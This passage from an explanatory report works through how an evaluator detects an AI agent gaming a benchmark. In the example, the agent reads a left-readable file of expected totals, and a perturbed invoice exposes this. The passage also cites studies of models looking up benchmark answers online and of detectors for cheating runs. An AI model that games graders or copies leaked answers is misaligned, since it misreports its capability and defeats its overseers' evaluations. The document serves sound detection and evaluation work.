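2. Build the honest baseline. Trusted reference agents pass 20 of the tasks 95% of the time, another 20 tasks 70% of the time and the last ten 40% of the time. They average 37 passes, with a variance of 20 × 0.0475 + 20 × 0.21 + 10 × 0.24 = 7.55.
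3. Test both kinds of consistency. For same-task consistency, chi-square is 9 × 1.2/7.55 = 1.43, and the lower-tail probability is 0.002. But an honest agent good enough to pass 46 tasks would also vary less. The rough rule of half the pooled variance gives it a variance of 1.84, which raises the probability to 0.25, so skill could explain the steady scores. For across-task sameness, the evaluator removes the numbers and the words of the prompt from the reports. Reports on the same task are then only 0.02 more alike than reports on different tasks, compared with 0.25 for the reference agents. That is odd, but an honest agent might use a template.
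4. Rerun with a disturbance. The evaluator changes one invoice in every folder. The reference agents usually report the new total and never the old one. The suspect agent reports the old total in 44 of the 50 tasks, although it no longer matches the invoices.
5. Read the transcripts. In those 44 tasks, the agent opened a file of expected totals. In the other six, it added up the invoices.
6. Inspect the grader. The benchmark's designers had left the grader's answer file readable in 44 tasks. After the evaluator removes the files, the agent averages 33 passes, with a variance of 7.9.

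The evaluator investigated because of the low variance, but the first strong evidence came from changing the invoices. Real evaluators have made similar changes. Hamin and Edelman describe how the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking the website that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

An evaluator who controls the benchmark should consider inspecting the grader first. On three benchmarks, Zheng, Di and colleagues recovered 77% to 100% of known exploit routes from the task files alone, for about $2 per task. But a flaw in the grader does not prove that an agent gamed it. On one task they studied, one agent worked from the data and another copied leaked answers, and both got full marks.

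None of the studies discussed here measures how much a variance check would add to these other methods. Belenky and colleagues made that kind of comparison for a different pair of detectors. Their full-text detector caught 143 of 167 cheating runs. Adding the detector trained on actions alone caught seven more but raised 43 new false alarms among 333 other runs.

The same comparison for a variance check would require many labeled runs of each task by the same agent. *Terminal Wrench* averages fewer than four cheating runs and three honest ones per task-model pair. The main TextArena results use five sessions per game, which is too few for a low-variance test.
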